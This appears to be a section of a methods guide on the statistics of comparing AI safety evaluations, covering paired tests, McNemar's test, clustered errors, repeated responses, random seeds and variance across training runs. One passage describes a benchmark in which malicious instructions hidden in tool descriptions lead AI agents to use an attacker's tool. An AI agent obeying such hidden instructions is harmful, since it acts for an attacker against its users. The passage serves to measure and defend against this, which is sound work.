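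Pairing also reduces standard errors in real comparisons. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) scored six small open models on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Pairing cut the standard error of a typical difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with either method. Pairing changes whether a difference is significant only when the difference is close to the significance threshold, as it is in the running example.

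### Why shared failures matter

How much pairing helps depends on the failure rates of A and B and on how often both methods fail on the same prompt. The next table keeps the rates at 10% and 6% and varies the number of prompts on which both fail.

| Prompts on which both fail | Discordant prompts | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 | 1.13 points |
| 12 | 24 | 1.62 points |
| 6 | 36 | 1.99 points |
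| 0 | 48 | 2.30 points |

Each shared failure lowers the discordant count by two prompts. If A's and B's failures were unrelated, they would coincide on about two prompts, and pairing would neither help nor hurt. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, which deals with pairs of medical tests, gives a range for the discordant share. For these rates, the range runs from 4%, the gap between them, to 14.8%, the share expected from unrelated failures. The share can reach 16% if the two methods never fail on the same prompt, as in the last row.

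Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference when the two methods tend to fail on the same prompts. If almost every prompt is safe under both methods, their scores agree nearly everywhere, but the covariance is still close to zero unless they also share failures.

Pairing therefore does not reduce the standard error when one method never fails. Suppose the evaluator compares A with the stricter method that gave no harmful answers on the 300 prompts. Because that method's results never vary, the covariance is zero, and the standard error of the 10-point gap is 1.73 points, the same as A's own. Developers who compare a very safe model with an older one are often close to this situation.

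Pairing can even increase the standard error. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) tested a method that has a model rate candidate answers for helpfulness and risk, then chooses one within a risk budget. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test with 11,435 questions, the method raised the accuracy of Llama 2 13B from 39.3% under one baseline to 54.4%. It corrected 4,270 of the baseline's wrong answers but missed 2,543 questions that the baseline got right. Both were right on 17% of the questions, less than the 21% expected if their results were independent, so the paired standard error is 0.71 points, compared with 0.65 unpaired. The paired figure is the correct one, though the choice makes no practical difference to a 15-point gap.

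### Clustering the differences

The paired interval of 0.8 to 7.2 treats the 24 discordant prompts as independent, but they come from only 14 source requests. Four of those requests account for 12 of the 18 prompts on which only A fails.

To allow for this, the evaluator applies the clustered formula for a single rate to the paired differences. Adding the differences within each request gives the last column of the table that introduced the running example. The evaluator then subtracts the expected total per request, 12/60 = 0.2, from each of these totals and squares the results.

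| Number of source requests | A's count minus B's | Deviation from 0.2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +3 | 2.8 | 31.36 |
| 6 | +1 | 0.8 | 3.84 |
| 2 | −2 | −2.2 | 9.68 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.2 | 2.88 |
| 46 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.84 |

The contributions add up to 49.6, so the standard error is √49.6/300, or 2.35 points. The interval runs from −0.6 to 8.6 and again includes zero. The small-sample corrections for 60 clusters widen it slightly, from −0.7 to 8.7.

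The design effect for the difference is 2.1, compared with 3.8 for A's rate alone. Part of what makes a request dangerous affects both methods in all five templates, so it cancels out in the difference. Pairing therefore reduces the variance by a larger proportion once the evaluator accounts for clusters. It reduces the clustered variance by 61%, and without it the evaluator would need about 154 requests per method instead of 60.

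A regression analysis can lose the benefit of pairing if the model has no term for the individual question. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a model with a term for the subject of each question but not for the question itself. The standard error of a difference was 1.57 points, almost the same as the unpaired value. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30. An evaluator who uses this kind of model for safety scores should include a term for the prompt as well as one for the source request.

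### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares paired yes-or-no outcomes using only the discordant prompts, where one method gave a harmful answer and the other didn't. If neither method is more prone to harmful answers, a discordant prompt is equally likely to count against A or B. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption. Evaluators usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05.

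The exact form of the test uses binomial probabilities. The chance of 6 or fewer heads in 24 tosses of a fair coin is 0.0113. Doubling it to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives p = 0.023.

The mid-p form counts only half the probability of the observed split. The chance of exactly 6 heads is 0.0080, and subtracting it from the two-sided exact value gives p = 0.015.

The chi-squared form replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve. Writing b for the prompts on which only A fails and c for those on which only B fails, the test statistic is

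χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 12²/24 = 6.0

which gives p = 0.014. This is almost the same calculation as dividing the gap by its paired standard error. The only difference is that the test leaves out the squared gap from the variance, because it assumes a true gap of zero. Some textbooks subtract 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring, a continuity correction that raises the p-value to 0.025.

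*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculates how often each form of the test finds a difference when none exists, across 9,595 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 pairs), success rate and strength of association. A perfect test would have a false positive rate of 5%.

| Form | p for 18 against 6 | Average false positive rate | Highest false positive rate |
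|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.023 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 0.015 | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Chi-squared | 0.014 | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Chi-squared with correction | 0.025 | 1.9% | 3.6% |

Like the exact interval, the exact test is too cautious because counts are whole numbers. With 24 discordant prompts, its result is significant at the 5% level only if the split is 18 to 6 or more uneven, which happens by chance 2.3% of the time. With the mid-p test, a split of 17 to 7 is also significant, which raises the false positive rate for exactly 24 discordant prompts to 6.4%. But the number of discordant prompts varies between benchmarks, and when averaged over that variation, the mid-p test's false positive rate stayed below 5% in every case that Fagerland and colleagues examined.

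They recommend the mid-p test for any situation, and the uncorrected chi-squared test for researchers who can accept slightly too many false positives. They advise against the exact and continuity-corrected tests because both miss more real differences. To detect a 15-point difference with 80% probability, the exact test needed 113 pairs on average and the mid-p test 104. Researchers who need a guaranteed limit on false positives can use a more complicated exact test that also uses the agreeing pairs.

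Their advice suits safety benchmarks with independent prompts. They did not test samples as large as 300, but the number of discordant prompts matters more than the total, and 24 is well within the range they covered.

None of these forms allows for clusters. For the running example, the evaluator can instead toss one coin per source request and reverse the sign of that request's whole difference if it lands heads. Of all the possible combinations of heads and tails, 13% give a total at least as far from zero as the observed 12, so p = 0.13. The evidence for B, which looked fairly strong at p = 0.023, is therefore weak when each request is treated as one unit. With one prompt per request, this procedure is the same as the exact McNemar test.

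### The smallest number of discordant prompts

If d prompts are discordant and all of them count against the same method, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × (½)ᵈ

When all the discordant prompts favor the same method, five give p = 0.0625 and six give p = 0.031. With fewer than six, the difference cannot be significant at the 0.05 level in the exact test, however large the benchmark is. More are needed when some favor the other method.

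| Prompts on which only B fails | Prompts on which only A must fail for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 17 |

If every prompt on which the two methods differ favors the same method, the mid-p test needs five such prompts to reach significance at the 0.05 level, and the chi-squared test needs four. The exact p-value for four is 0.125, so a significant chi-squared result from so few prompts deserves little trust.

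The two stricter methods in the running example gave 3 and 0 harmful answers in 300, so they can have at most three discordant prompts. The exact p-value is 0.25, which means the test could not have found a statistically significant difference between them.

Small counts also make a significant result fragile. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which used exact McNemar tests to compare models on medical examination questions, warns that a significant comparison can depend on a few items. Suppose a person rechecks the judge's verdicts on A and B and finds that two of the 18 answers counted against A alone were harmless. The split becomes 16 to 6 and p rises to 0.052. An evaluator with few discordant prompts should therefore read the answers to all of these prompts, which takes little time.

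### An interval that works near zero

The simple paired interval, the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has the same faults as the Wald interval for a single rate. For example, its width is zero when the two methods agree on every prompt.

Tango's score interval, published in 1998, applies Wilson's idea to a paired difference. It contains every gap θ that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated as if θ were the true gap. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the test statistic, which in the notation used here is

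T(θ) = (b − c − nθ)/√(n[2q + θ(1 − θ)])

Here q is the best estimate of the share of prompts on which only B fails, given a gap of θ. It is the larger solution of

2nq² + [(2n − b + c)θ − b − c]q − cθ(1 − θ) = 0

Only B fails on a share q of prompts and only A fails on a share q + θ, so the expression in square brackets under the root is again the discordant share minus the squared gap. The interval's limits are the values of θ at which T is 1.96 and −1.96, which a computer can find by trial and error. At θ = 0, the square of T is McNemar's chi-squared statistic without continuity correction, so the interval excludes zero exactly when that test rejects a zero gap at the 5% level.

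| Only A fails | Only B fails | Simple interval, points | Tango interval, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 0.8 to 7.2 | 0.9 to 7.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.7 to 4.3 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.1 to 2.1 | −0.3 to 2.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0 | −1.3 to 1.3 |

With 24 discordant prompts, the two intervals are close. With three discordant prompts, the simple upper limit is much too low. Tango's upper limit of 2.90 points in the third row equals the Wilson limit for 3 harmful answers in 300, as it should if the other method never gives a harmful answer.

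Newcombe's interval is a reasonable alternative that needs no trial and error. It combines the two methods' Wilson intervals and allows for the correlation between their scores. For A and B it runs from 0.8 to 7.5 points.

Both intervals assume independent prompts. To adjust roughly for clusters, the evaluator can divide n, b and c by the design effect of the difference before using Tango's formula. With a design effect of 2.1, the interval for A and B becomes −0.8 to 9.5 points, compared with −0.6 to 8.6 for the clustered interval.

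### Testing paired intervals by simulation

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons of two models on the same questions, using the same benchmark sizes and random success rates as in their single-model experiment. They added a correlation between the models, usually positive. For each question, they drew two correlated numbers from bell curves, one for each model, and counted a model as successful if its number was above zero. They centred the curves so that each model succeeded at its chosen rate.

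Their Bayesian interval uses the same structure in reverse, working from the data back to two success rates and a correlation. The program draws random values for these three quantities and, as in their clustered model, weights each draw by how well it predicts the data. The data are four counts (both methods succeed, only the first does, only the second does, neither does). On small benchmarks, the simple paired interval and the bootstrap contained the true difference much less often than they should have, while the Bayesian interval came close to its stated coverage. A Bayesian interval that ignored the pairing also did reasonably well but was usually wider.

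Bowyer and colleagues' main comparison favoured the Bayesian interval, as their experiment with clusters had, because its priors matched the simulated data. They therefore repeated the test with other distributions of success rates and with fixed rates. When the two models had the same fixed rate, the simple paired interval and the Bayesian one had very similar coverage. As the gap between the models' rates widened, the Bayesian interval had better coverage than the simple one. Coverage at equal rates determines how often an evaluator declares a winner when there is none, so these results give little reason to expect more false winners from the simple interval.

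The simulation did not include Tango's or Newcombe's paired interval, or benchmarks with more than 100 questions, so it supports replacing the simple interval on small benchmarks but does not show that the replacement must be Bayesian. The simple interval can also be unreliable on larger benchmarks when failure rates are low, as they often are in safety testing. If one method never fails and the other fails 1% of the time, the simple interval equals the Wald interval for that 1% rate, which covers the true value only 80% of the time with 300 prompts.

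As with the clustered model after a clean run, the Bayesian interval for A and B needs far more than 10,000 random draws.

### Overlapping intervals

A's Wald interval is 6.6% to 13.4% and B's is 3.3% to 8.7%. These intervals overlap between 6.6% and 8.7%, but the paired interval for the difference, computed under the same independence assumption, excludes zero. Readers often compare two methods by checking whether their separate intervals overlap, and here that check would miss the difference.

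Two 95% Wald intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the scores exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), which is 6.1 points here. In an unpaired test, the gap is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 4.3 points. This threshold is lower because two independent errors are rarely both extreme in opposite directions. Pairing lowers it further, to 3.2 points. When the standard errors are equal and the prompts differ, intervals that just touch correspond to p = 0.006, so requiring the intervals not to overlap is much stricter than testing at the 5% level.

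If the separate Wald intervals for the two methods do not overlap, the paired interval for their difference excludes zero, as long as all three standard errors treat clusters in the same way. This holds even if the scores are negatively correlated, because the paired standard error can never exceed SE_A + SE_B.

Checking whether one method's interval contains the other's measured rate leads to the opposite mistake. B's rate of 6% is outside A's interval, but this comparison ignores the uncertainty in B's rate.

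A reader cannot calculate the paired interval from two published rates and their intervals alone. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) describes the same problem in medicine, where authors usually summarise paired studies as if they were unpaired. An evaluator should therefore publish the paired interval and the counts of discordant prompts.

### Showing that two methods are about equally safe

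A non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equal. For A and B, the clustered interval includes both zero and an 8-point advantage for B, so the data are compatible with B having no benefit and with B preventing most of A's harmful answers.

Evaluators easily make this mistake when they want to show that a safety method has no side effects. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also tested their method on HHH, a set of 221 multiple-choice questions about helpful, honest and harmless answers. Most of the differences between the method and the baselines were not significant. They sensibly did not claim that the method was better on this set, but they concluded that it improved safety "without degrading helpfulness".

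The published counts do not establish that the method did no harm to accuracy. With Llama 2 13B, the method was right on 23 questions that one baseline got wrong, and wrong on 38 that the baseline got right. The difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07), but the interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 0.1. Against another baseline, the split was 41 to 42 (p = 1.00), and the interval still runs from −8.5 to 7.6 points. With the smallest model, the split against one baseline was 31 to 56, a significant loss for the method (p = 0.0097). Nguyen and Tran-Thanh used the continuity-corrected test, which is less likely to find a significant difference and therefore more likely to miss harm.

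To support a claim of equivalence, the evaluator chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and tests two hypotheses, that the true gap is at least δ and that it is at most −δ. Rejecting both at the 5% level shows that the gap lies within the margin. The evaluator can do this by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

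For A and B, the paired and clustered 90% interval for the difference is 0.1 to 7.9 points. It extends past the 5-point margin, so the evaluator cannot claim equivalence. The evaluator cannot claim a difference either, because the 95% interval includes zero. Sixty source requests are too few to decide whether the methods are equivalent or different.

Now suppose B and a cheaper version of B disagree on eight unrelated prompts, four in each direction, so both give the same number of harmful answers. The standard error is √((8/300)/300), or 0.94 points, and the 90% interval is −1.6 to 1.6. This interval lies within a margin of 2 points either way, so the two versions are equivalent at that margin. If they had disagreed on 40 prompts, 20 in each direction, the interval would be −3.5 to 3.5, which is too wide to show equivalence. McNemar's test gives p = 1 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish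 good evidence of equivalence from a lack of evidence.

An evaluator who only needs to show that a new method is not much worse can use a one-sided test. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* describes a score test by Nam for this purpose, which agrees with Tango's interval because both use the same formula. In the example with eight disagreements, T(0.02) is −1.81, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.035. The evaluator can therefore still reject a 2-point disadvantage, using a test that works better than the simple interval at low counts.

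The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results and base it on the size of the rates being compared. A 5-point margin may be reasonable for an over-refusal rate of 20%. With the same margin for harmful responses, a method that fails on 2% of prompts could count as equivalent to one that fails on 0.2%, although the first produces ten times as many harmful answers.

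## Repeated responses, shared random seeds and repeated training

The comparison of A and B has so far used one response to each prompt and one model per method. Chance can affect the result in three ways. The benchmark could have contained different prompts, the model could have answered the same prompt differently, and, if the method involves training, another training run could have produced a different model. Collecting more responses does not make up for having few prompts, and neither more responses nor more prompts can make up for having only one training run.

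### Splitting the variance between prompts and responses

As before, the variance of a single score has two parts: V_prompt, the variance between prompts of x, the chance of a harmful answer, and V_response, the average of x(1 − x). If the evaluator averages the scores of K independent responses to each prompt, x(1 − x) becomes x(1 − x)/K, so only the second part shrinks:

variance of a prompt's average = V_prompt + V_response/K

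Averaging over n independent prompts gives

standard error = √((V_prompt + V_response/K)/n)

The K responses to a prompt form a cluster, so Miller warns against pooling them. Some evaluators treat all nK responses as independent trials. Their formula, √(p(1 − p)/(nK)), divides V_prompt by K as well, as though every response came from a new prompt.

The table shows three sets of probabilities of a harmful answer, each of which could have produced method A's 30 harmful answers out of 300. The middle row fits the running example, where all 20 prompts from four source requests drew harmful answers, as did 10 of the 30 prompts from six others.

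| Chance of a harmful answer | Standard error, K = 1 | K = 5 | Unlimited K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 prompts always, 270 never | 1.73 points | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 20 prompts always, 30 one time in three, 250 never | 1.73 points | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Every prompt one time in ten | 1.73 points | 0.77 | 0 |

The pooled formula gives 0.77 points for K = 5 in every row, which is correct only for the last row. In the middle row, the 1,500 responses give the same precision as about 374 independent responses.

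The evaluator can get the right standard error by averaging the K scores on each prompt and dividing the standard deviation of these averages by √n, without knowing V_prompt and V_response separately. If prompts share source requests, the clustered formula works on the averages in the same way. Extra responses then help even less, because they don't reduce the variance from differences between requests. In the middle row, five responses per prompt lower A's clustered standard error only from 3.38 to 3.29 points.

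### How many responses to collect

Miller works an example in which x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The average of x(1 − x) is then 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and the variance of x is 1/12. Compared with a single response per prompt, the variance of the score becomes

(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / (1/4) = (1 + 2/K)/3

Two responses per prompt cut the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. More responses can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts. Miller advises raising K until V_response/K is much smaller than V_prompt, after which more responses barely change the standard error.

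The two-thirds limit is specific to that example. In the middle row of the table, V_response is 0.022 and V_prompt is 0.068, so responses account for only a quarter of the variance, and increasing K cannot remove more than that. Safety benchmarks will often be like this if a model reliably refuses most prompts and reliably fails on a few.

A small pilot that runs each prompt twice shows which situation applies. Two responses to the same prompt get different verdicts with probability 2x(1 − x), so half the share of prompts on which the two runs disagree estimates V_response. With the chances in the middle row, two runs of method A would disagree on about 4.4% of prompts.

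An evaluator who can write new prompts should usually do that before collecting repeated responses. With 1,500 responses in total, using 1,500 unrelated prompts gives a standard error of 0.77 points, however the variance splits between prompts and responses to the same prompt. Using 300 prompts with five responses each gives a standard error between 0.77 and 1.73 points, depending on that split. Repeated responses make sense when good prompts are scarce or take a lot of work to check, or when the claim is only about the prompts in the benchmark. In the last case, V_prompt drops out and the variance is inversely proportional to K.

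On some multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can eliminate response noise. If the answer is a single token (a word or part of a word), the evaluator can use the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer as the score, which gives x directly. This does not work for most safety prompts, where the judge needs a full written response.

### Why a lower temperature does not help

The sampling temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so in principle the same prompt always gets the same response. Miller advises against using temperature 0 to remove response noise unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

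In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, x is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if it had a 60% chance of doing so before, and always gets it wrong if it had a 40% chance, so every x becomes 0 or 1. V_response falls from 1/6 to zero, but V_prompt rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single response is still 1/4, but repeated responses can no longer reduce any of it.

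Wang found this pattern in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Most of the noise in comparisons between models came from the responses at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total stayed the same.

The lower temperature can also change the rate. If x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at temperature 0. When harmful answers are rare, the shift understates the risk. Suppose a method answers 100 of the 300 prompts harmfully 30% of the time and the others never, and that the first token determines whether the response is a refusal. Its harmful-response rate is 10% at the normal temperature and 0% at temperature 0. Longer responses do not follow such a simple rule, but finding no harmful responses at temperature 0 is still weak evidence about a product that runs at a higher temperature.

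*The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how refusals change with the random seed and the temperature, recommends temperature 0 for safety-critical applications because behaviour is most stable there. Refusal decisions flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0, so even temperature 0 did not make the responses fully repeatable. The paper's recommendation is about running a model, so it does not contradict Miller's advice about measuring one. An evaluator should test at the temperature users will get.

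The same study found that judging each prompt by a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. These errors matter for listing the dangerous prompts, but they do not bias the harmful-response rate. A single response to a prompt scores 1 with probability x, so the average over prompts is correct in expectation.

### Harmful per response, or harmful at least once

With several responses to each prompt, an evaluator can report two different rates. The rate per response is the share of all nK responses that are harmful, which estimates the average of x. The any-of-K rate is the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in K tries, which estimates the average of

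1 − (1 − x)ᴷ

The rate per response applies to someone who asks once. The any-of-K rate is often more relevant to deliberate misuse, because it applies to someone who keeps asking until the model complies. It rises with K, so an any-of-5 rate from one developer is not comparable to an any-of-20 rate from another.

The rate per response and the any-of-5 rate don't determine each other. All three rows of the table above have a rate per response of 10%, but their any-of-5 rates are 10%, 15% and 41%. The any-of-5 rates differ because a user who keeps trying will get a failure on many more prompts when failures are random and spread over many prompts than when a few prompts always fail.

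Kaur found this problem in the Claude 2 model card's count of 4 in 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1, giving 1,640 judged responses, but the count of four is of prompts. The exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% therefore applies to the rate per prompt. Kaur points out that nobody can recover the rate per response, which describes what users receive.

If a prompt was counted when any of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the 1,640. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses were affected on one of the four prompts. If that means two or three out of five, the range narrows to between 5 and 18 harmful responses, but the highest possible rate is still more than three times the lowest. The number of harmful responses doesn't determine the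 number of prompts either. If Anthropic had reported only that 10 of 1,640 responses were harmful, those responses could have come from anywhere between 2 and 10 prompts.

Readers can still get a rough interval for the rate per response. If a prompt produces a harmful response with probability x, the chance of at least one in five responses being harmful is between x and 5x. The rate per response is therefore between one fifth of the any-of-5 rate and the full any-of-5 rate. Applied to the published interval, this gives 0.07% to 3.09%. The upper limit is unchanged, so the disclosure does support a claim that the rate is low, but the lower limit is almost useless. Publishing the number of harmful responses on each of the four prompts would have let readers estimate the rate per response directly.

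### Response noise when comparing two methods

Repeated responses can help more in a paired comparison than with a single rate. Responses from two methods to the same prompt are independent once the prompt is fixed, so pairing cannot cancel any response noise. It cancels only what the two methods have in common, which is how dangerous each prompt is:

variance of the gap = [V_prompt(A − B) + (V_response(A) + V_response(B))/K]/n

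V_prompt(A − B) is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two methods' chances of a harmful answer. If A and B have nearly the same chance on every prompt, this variance is close to zero, and almost all the remaining noise comes from the responses.

Wang measured response noise and prompt noise for more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models, comparing every model with every other on the same questions. At ordinary temperatures of 0.7 to 1, response noise was larger than prompt noise in most tests. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, for example, the standard error of the gap between two typical models was about 6 points with neither pairing nor averaging. Pairing or averaging alone reduced it to 4 points, and using both reduced it to 1 or 2. For successive versions of a model in training, tested on software repair tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks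 was only about a sixth of that from the responses, so averaging 36 responses per task would cut the total standard error by about three quarters.

Wang also noticed that when two models have similar accuracy and give one response per question, the variance of the difference between their scores is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's own scores. This would happen if the questions' success chances followed a beta distribution with d = 1 (as used for source requests in the beta-binomial model) and both models had the same chance on each question. Half of each model's variance would then come from the questions and cancel in the difference. The other half would come from the responses, and its sum over the two models would be p(1 − p).

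An estimate of V_prompt from a few responses per prompt needs a correction. Each prompt's average over K scores includes response noise, so the variance of these averages overstates V_prompt by V_response/K. Adding prompts does not reduce this bias. When Wang estimated the prompt noise between two models from five responses per question on a mathematics test, the typical error without the correction was about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

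To measure response noise, some evaluators repeat the whole benchmark K times and take the standard deviation of the K overall scores. Calculating the variance of the responses to each prompt and then averaging over prompts is far more precise. In Wang's example with 100 questions and five runs, the first method's estimate has 500 times the variance of the second's.

All of Wang's data come from tests that score answers as correct or incorrect, and Wang says the findings may not carry over to other kinds of test. Safety benchmarks may differ because of what they compare. Models of similar ability tend to do badly on the same questions, so their chances of answering each question correctly nearly cancel in the difference A − B. A new safety method, however, is meant to reliably refuse prompts that the old method usually fails, and such prompts add to V_prompt(A − B). Wang also ignored clustering,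 which would increase the prompt part of the variance and leave the response part unchanged. A safety evaluator should therefore measure the split between the two parts in a pilot before collecting many responses per prompt.

### One random seed for a whole run

The formulas above assume that chance affects each prompt independently. But a single random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, can affect many prompts at once. The verdicts within a run are then correlated even when the prompts are unrelated.

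*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) found that verdicts in Agent Security Bench can depend on a Python seed. The benchmark has 400 cases that test whether AI agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the descriptions of their software tools, and an attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool. The seed affects the order in which the benchmark lists the available tools, and some agents favour tools near the top. On a server set up to give repeatable answers, two runs with the same seed agreed on every case. Changing the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts, but changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled, so the overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points.

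If cases varied independently, the variance of the overall rate from run to run would be V_response/n. Bounite and Iklassov estimated this quantity from the share of cases on which two runs disagree, and compared it with the variance they observed. Averaged over seven agents, the observed variance was 1.7 times the predicted variance. Simulations with independent cases produced a ratio at least that high only 1.6% of the time. Bounite and Iklassov then changed the code so that each case got its own shuffled order, derived from a random key and the case's identity. For the three agents they ran under twelve such keys, the ratio was 0.9.

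A very weak correlation is enough to cause this. By the design effect formula, a factor of 1.7 with 400 cases requires an average correlation of 0.7/399, or about 0.002, between the verdicts on two cases, which is too weak to notice by looking at pairs of cases. Adding cases does not remove it, because every new case in the run depends on the same seed. The remedy is to give each prompt its own seed, or to repeat the run with several seeds and measure how much the overall rate varies.

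When several runs are available, the evaluator can use a randomization test. Suppose there are six runs with a defence and six without, each with its own random key. If the defence has no effect, the labels "with" and "without" are arbitrary, and there are 924 ways to assign six of each to the twelve runs. The p-value is the share of these assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The test does not assume that cases are independent, because it treats the run as the unit.

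Bounite and Iklassov compared this test with McNemar's test on one run per method. They took twelve undefended runs of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and split them at random into two groups of six. They then made a random set of attacks fail in every run of one group. They repeated this process 2,000 times for each effect size.

| True effect | Randomization test, six runs per method | McNemar's test, one run per method |
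|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% significant | 0.0% significant |
| 2 points | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| 3 points | 100% | 29.5% |

The randomization test used six times as many responses, so the table shows the value of repeated runs more than the superiority of one test over the other. All the replicates also come from the same twelve runs, and Bounite and Iklassov say that the percentages only illustrate the test's power. The two tests also support different claims. The randomization test checks whether the defence changes the rate on these 400 cases. Its p-value applies only to those cases, and an evaluator who wants to generalise would still have to account for their coming from only ten scenarios.

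Using the same random seeds for both methods makes the comparison even more precise, for the same reason that pairing by prompt does. One defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. In single runs of Llama-3.1-8B, it appeared to lower the attack success rate by 4.5 points with one seed and by 1.8 with another. A test planned in advance used eight new seeds, each run with and without the defence. The rate was lower with the defence for every seed, by 4.8 points on average (p = 0.016 after correction for two comparisons).

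### Comparing training methods

Suppose an evaluator trains one model with method A and another with method B. A paired test can show that one model gives fewer harmful answers than the other, but not that its training method is better, because the evaluator has only one model from each method. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the training examples, so another run of method A would have produced a different model. With enough prompts, a paired test would probably find a significant difference even between two models trained by the same method.

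Differences of this kind can be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports repeating the same further training of a model five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. If these were harmful-response rates on 300 independent prompts, the difference would be significant even in an unpaired test (p = 0.008), but it would be wrong to conclude that one training method is safer. This variation does not undermine the study's main finding, because further training made the model substantially more harmful in every case.

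*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a method for training models to refuse more selectively. Two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds differed by up to 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe responses and by up to 8.0 points in over-refusal on XSTest. Both differences are as large as many that papers present as improvements.

Earlier stages of training also contribute to the variation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models using 25 sets of pretraining data, several pretraining runs per set and two seeds for the later safety training. The choice of data explained 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run 32% and the safety-training seed 19%, though all three figures are uncertain. Two models that shared a pretraining run failed on almost the same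 prompts, with a correlation of 0.98 after correction for response noise, compared with 0.81 for models from separate runs on the same data. Pairing by prompt should therefore work best when both methods start from the same pretrained model.

To compare methods, the evaluator has to train S models with each and test all of them on the same prompts. The variance of the average gap is then

variance = V_run/S + V_prompt/n + V_rest/(nS)

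V_run is the variance of a method's true rate across training runs, summed over the two methods. V_prompt is the variance across prompts of the difference between the methods' average chances. V_rest covers all other variation between runs on a single prompt, including the randomness of responses. Increasing K reduces only the part of V_rest that comes from the responses. When prompts share source requests, the two terms containing n need the clustered version.

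Suppose the evaluator trains five models with each method and gets these harmful-response rates on the 300 prompts:

| Method | Five training runs | Average | Variance between runs, squared points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8%, 8%, 10%, 11%, 13% | 10% | 4.5 |
| B | 4%, 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% | 6% | 2.5 |

The standard error for a claim about the two methods on these 300 prompts is √((4.5 + 2.5)/5), or 1.18 points. With ten runs, the multiplier from Student's t-distribution is 2.31, so the interval for the gap is 1.3 to 6.7 points.

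The standard error for a claim about new requests must also include V_prompt. For a single pair of models, the paired and clustered standard error is 2.35 points, which gives a variance of 5.5. Suppose that 3.5 of this comes from V_prompt and 2.0 from V_rest. The observed variance between runs, 7.0, also includes the 2.0 from V_rest, so V_run is 5.0. The next table gives the resulting standard errors.

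| Claim | One run per method | Five runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| These two trained models, new requests | 2.35 points | does not apply |
| The two training methods, these 300 prompts | 2.65 points | 1.18 points |
| The two training methods, new requests | 3.24 points | 2.21 points |

With one run per method, the standard error for the methods could not fall below √5.0, or 2.24 points, even with unlimited prompts. The evaluator also could not calculate this standard error, because a single run contains no information about V_run. With five runs, the interval for new requests is about −0.3 to 8.3 points. This is almost the same as the earlier interval for two single models, but it supports a claim about the methods.

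Papers that repeat training for each method usually do so only a few times. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), on safety training for reasoning models, used three seeds for its own method and three for standard training. It reports that its measure of sensitivity to prompt templates fell from 23.80 ± 2.36 to 11.92 ± 1.04. If the figures after the ± are standard deviations between runs, the standard error of the difference is 1.5, and the 95% interval, using the multiplier of 2.78 for so few runs, is about 7.7 to 16.0. Three seeds were therefore enough to confirm a drop of this size, though they would not have been enough to confirm a drop of 3.

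### What an interval pooled over six seeds covers

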